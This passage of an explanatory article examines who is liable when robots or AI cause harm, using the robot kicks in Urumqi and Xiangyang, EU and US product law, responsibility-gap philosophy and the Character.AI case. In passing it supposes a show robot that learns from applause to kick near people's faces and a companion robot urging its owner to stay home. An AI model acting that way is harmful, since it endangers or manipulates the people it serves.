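| AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | No | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
| AI Act, high-risk duties for products | August 2028 | Yes | Partly, through risks to fundamental rights |

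A breach of one law can also support a claim under another. If a maker ignored the Machinery Regulation's recording duty, a court could presume that its robot was defective. A lawyer for the man with depression might similarly argue that a breach of Article 5 was a breach of a safety rule. No court has settled that argument, and a judge might reply that Article 5 protects people's freedom to choose rather than their health.

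### Whether anyone deserves the blame

A court can order a company to pay without finding that anyone behaved badly. Some philosophers think learning machines make it impossible to find anyone who did. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that changes its own rules while in use may act in ways neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. Matthias concluded that people must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

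Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He thought that if such a weapon killed soldiers who were trying to surrender, it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who might have warned that the weapon would make its own choices. It would also be unfair to blame a commander who could not predict those choices. Blaming the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer a punishment. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

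The kick in Urumqi is a poor example of this gap. If the family is right, a manager was operating the robot next to a group of children. Even if he only started a stored routine, anyone could have foreseen that a kicking robot might hit a child within its reach. A better example would be a robot that adjusts its show to the applause and learns to kick close to people's faces, which nobody intended, because those kicks get the loudest cheers.

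Even then, Daniel Tigard and other critics deny that there is a responsibility gap. People can demand an explanation from those who sold and used the robot, and expect them to change what they do. The maker chose to let applause shape the robot's movements and could have set a minimum distance first. People can also judge whether the decision to release a machine that nobody can predict was reckless.

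This reply works well for careless makers but less well for careful ones. If a company tested its robot thoroughly, limited what it could learn and still failed to foresee a freak accident, perhaps nobody deserves blame. That need not be a problem, since people already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault, and strict liability still compensates the victim.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem into four gaps. People may be unable to find someone to blame, to get an explanation from those involved, to hold officials publicly to account, or to get engineers and users to accept their duties before anything goes wrong. Each gap needs a different remedy. Compensation would have paid for dental treatment for the girl in Xiangyang, but it would not have explained why the show took place so close to a kindergarten class.

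Companies also have a reason to exaggerate the gap. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if liability depended mainly on fault, the people who design and run AI agents might try to escape liability by pointing to the agents' autonomy. It also discusses the older problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

Blame for the failure of a whole system can also fall wrongly on the nearest human operator, even if that person had only limited control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island.

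Her idea of a crumple zone fits the Xiangyang case well. The museum attributed the accident to an employee who had misjudged the distance. He may well have done so, but someone else chose a robot that could kick, and someone let small children gather round it without a barrier. The idea fits the Urumqi case poorly, because the person at the controls was reportedly the park's manager, who presumably could have put up a fence.

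### Hilbert's five layers applied to the kick

Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, offers a method for tracing such decisions. His paper *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) compares an AI system to a child raised by many people. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes five layers of human choice: setting the system's objective, training it, deploying it, giving it instructions, and looking after it once it is in use. The table applies these layers to Urumqi.

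| Layer | Who made the choices | What they decided | What an investigator would need to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Unitree or whoever wrote the routine | To have the robot perform martial arts and keep its balance | Whether keeping away from people was also a goal |
| Training | Unitree and any firm that adapted the robot | How it moves and what it can detect | Whether it could have detected the boy and stopped |
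| Deployment | The park | To hold the show among children without a barrier | Whether the manual gave a safe distance |
| Instructions | The manager, according to the family | To start or steer the kicks | Which of the two he did |
| Care in use | Unitree and the park | How to respond to earlier accidents | Whether either knew about Xiangyang |

For each layer, Hilbert asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility. On the public evidence, the case against the park is the strongest. The park decided where the show took place, could easily have foreseen the danger, and could probably have prevented the injury with a cheap barrier. The manager may share the blame for continuing to kick as the robot approached the children.

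The case against Unitree depends on unpublished facts. If the robot ignored a stop command, or if Unitree advertised the routine as safe around children, the company would bear much more of the responsibility. The kick in Xiangyang happened almost seven months earlier. If Unitree knew about that incident, the company had time to warn its customers or limit the kick with a software update. But newspapers didn't report the incident widely until August 2026, so the company may not have known.

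The method is good for identifying people whom a quick search for a culprit would miss. It is less helpful for dividing responsibility among them, which Hilbert leaves to existing legal rules. Two judges could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about whether the park should pay half the damages or nearly all of them.

Hilbert's paper also discusses strict liability for people who choose to keep a high-risk agent, such as a wild animal. This rule would place all the responsibility on those who deploy, instruct and look after the agent. For a robot, the park would be liable and the maker would not, which is almost the reverse of the EU directive. The comparison with animals is limited because a robot has a maker who decides how hard it can kick. A child would be best protected if both the maker and the park were strictly liable, as they could be in France when the robot is defective.

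European law already contains some of the remedies that Hilbert proposes. He suggests making companies show that they took adequate care when foreseeable harm occurs, and the new directive includes presumptions of defect. For harm that many companies cause together, he cites an American toxic-waste law that can make one polluter pay the whole clean-up bill. The directive likewise lets the boy claim full compensation from one liable company. Hilbert's worry about slow courts still applies, since the family in Xiangyang waited nine months for a settlement and a contested lawsuit could take years.

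### Why the EU dropped electronic personality

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to study a more radical way to fill the gap, which was to eventually give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The idea has a precedent, since a company is also a legal person that people can sue, although it has no mind.

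But a robot, unlike a company, has only the money its owner gives it. If the robot in Xiangyang had been an electronic person with 20,000 yuan in its account, the girl's family could have won 150,000 yuan in court and collected at most 20,000. The law could require every robot to carry enough insurance, but then the insurance would protect the victim and the robot's legal personality would add nothing. Parliament's resolution also proposed compulsory insurance.

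More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected in a 2018 open letter, arguing that the proposal overestimated what robots could do and that existing forms of legal personality did not suit them. An expert group advising the Commission concluded in 2019 that robots did not need legal personality, because the law could attribute the harm they cause to existing people or organisations. Parliament itself took that view in 2020, and the Commission never proposed legal personality for robots.

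The strongest reason to reject electronic personality is that a company could present its robot as the responsible party, a concern the British drafters raised in 2011. The park in Urumqi did this as a joke when it hung an apology on the robot. If the robot had had electronic personality, the park's lawyers could have seriously argued that it was responsible.

### How American law differs

In the United States, product liability is mainly governed by state law. Most states hold makers, and often shops, strictly liable for defective products. If one robot left the factory with a faulty joint and kicked without a command, the boy would not have to prove carelessness. If he claimed that the whole design was unsafe, many states would require him to show that a reasonable alternative existed, such as a sensor that stops the kick when someone is too close. He would need an engineer to testify that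 the alternative would work at an acceptable cost.

American claimants can usually demand far more documents from a defendant than Europeans could before the new directive. They can also ask a jury for punitive damages if a company knowingly ignored a danger. But the United States has no nationwide equivalent of the European presumptions for complex technology. A park might ask parents to sign a waiver, and states differ on whether a parent can give up a child's right to sue.

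A robot is plainly a product, but American courts have disagreed about whether software by itself is one. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that England's Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software as a product, as the EU will. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a teenage user. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case matters to makers of companion robots because they might try to defend what a robot says, such as a plea that its owner stay at home, as free speech, even though they couldn't defend a kick that way.
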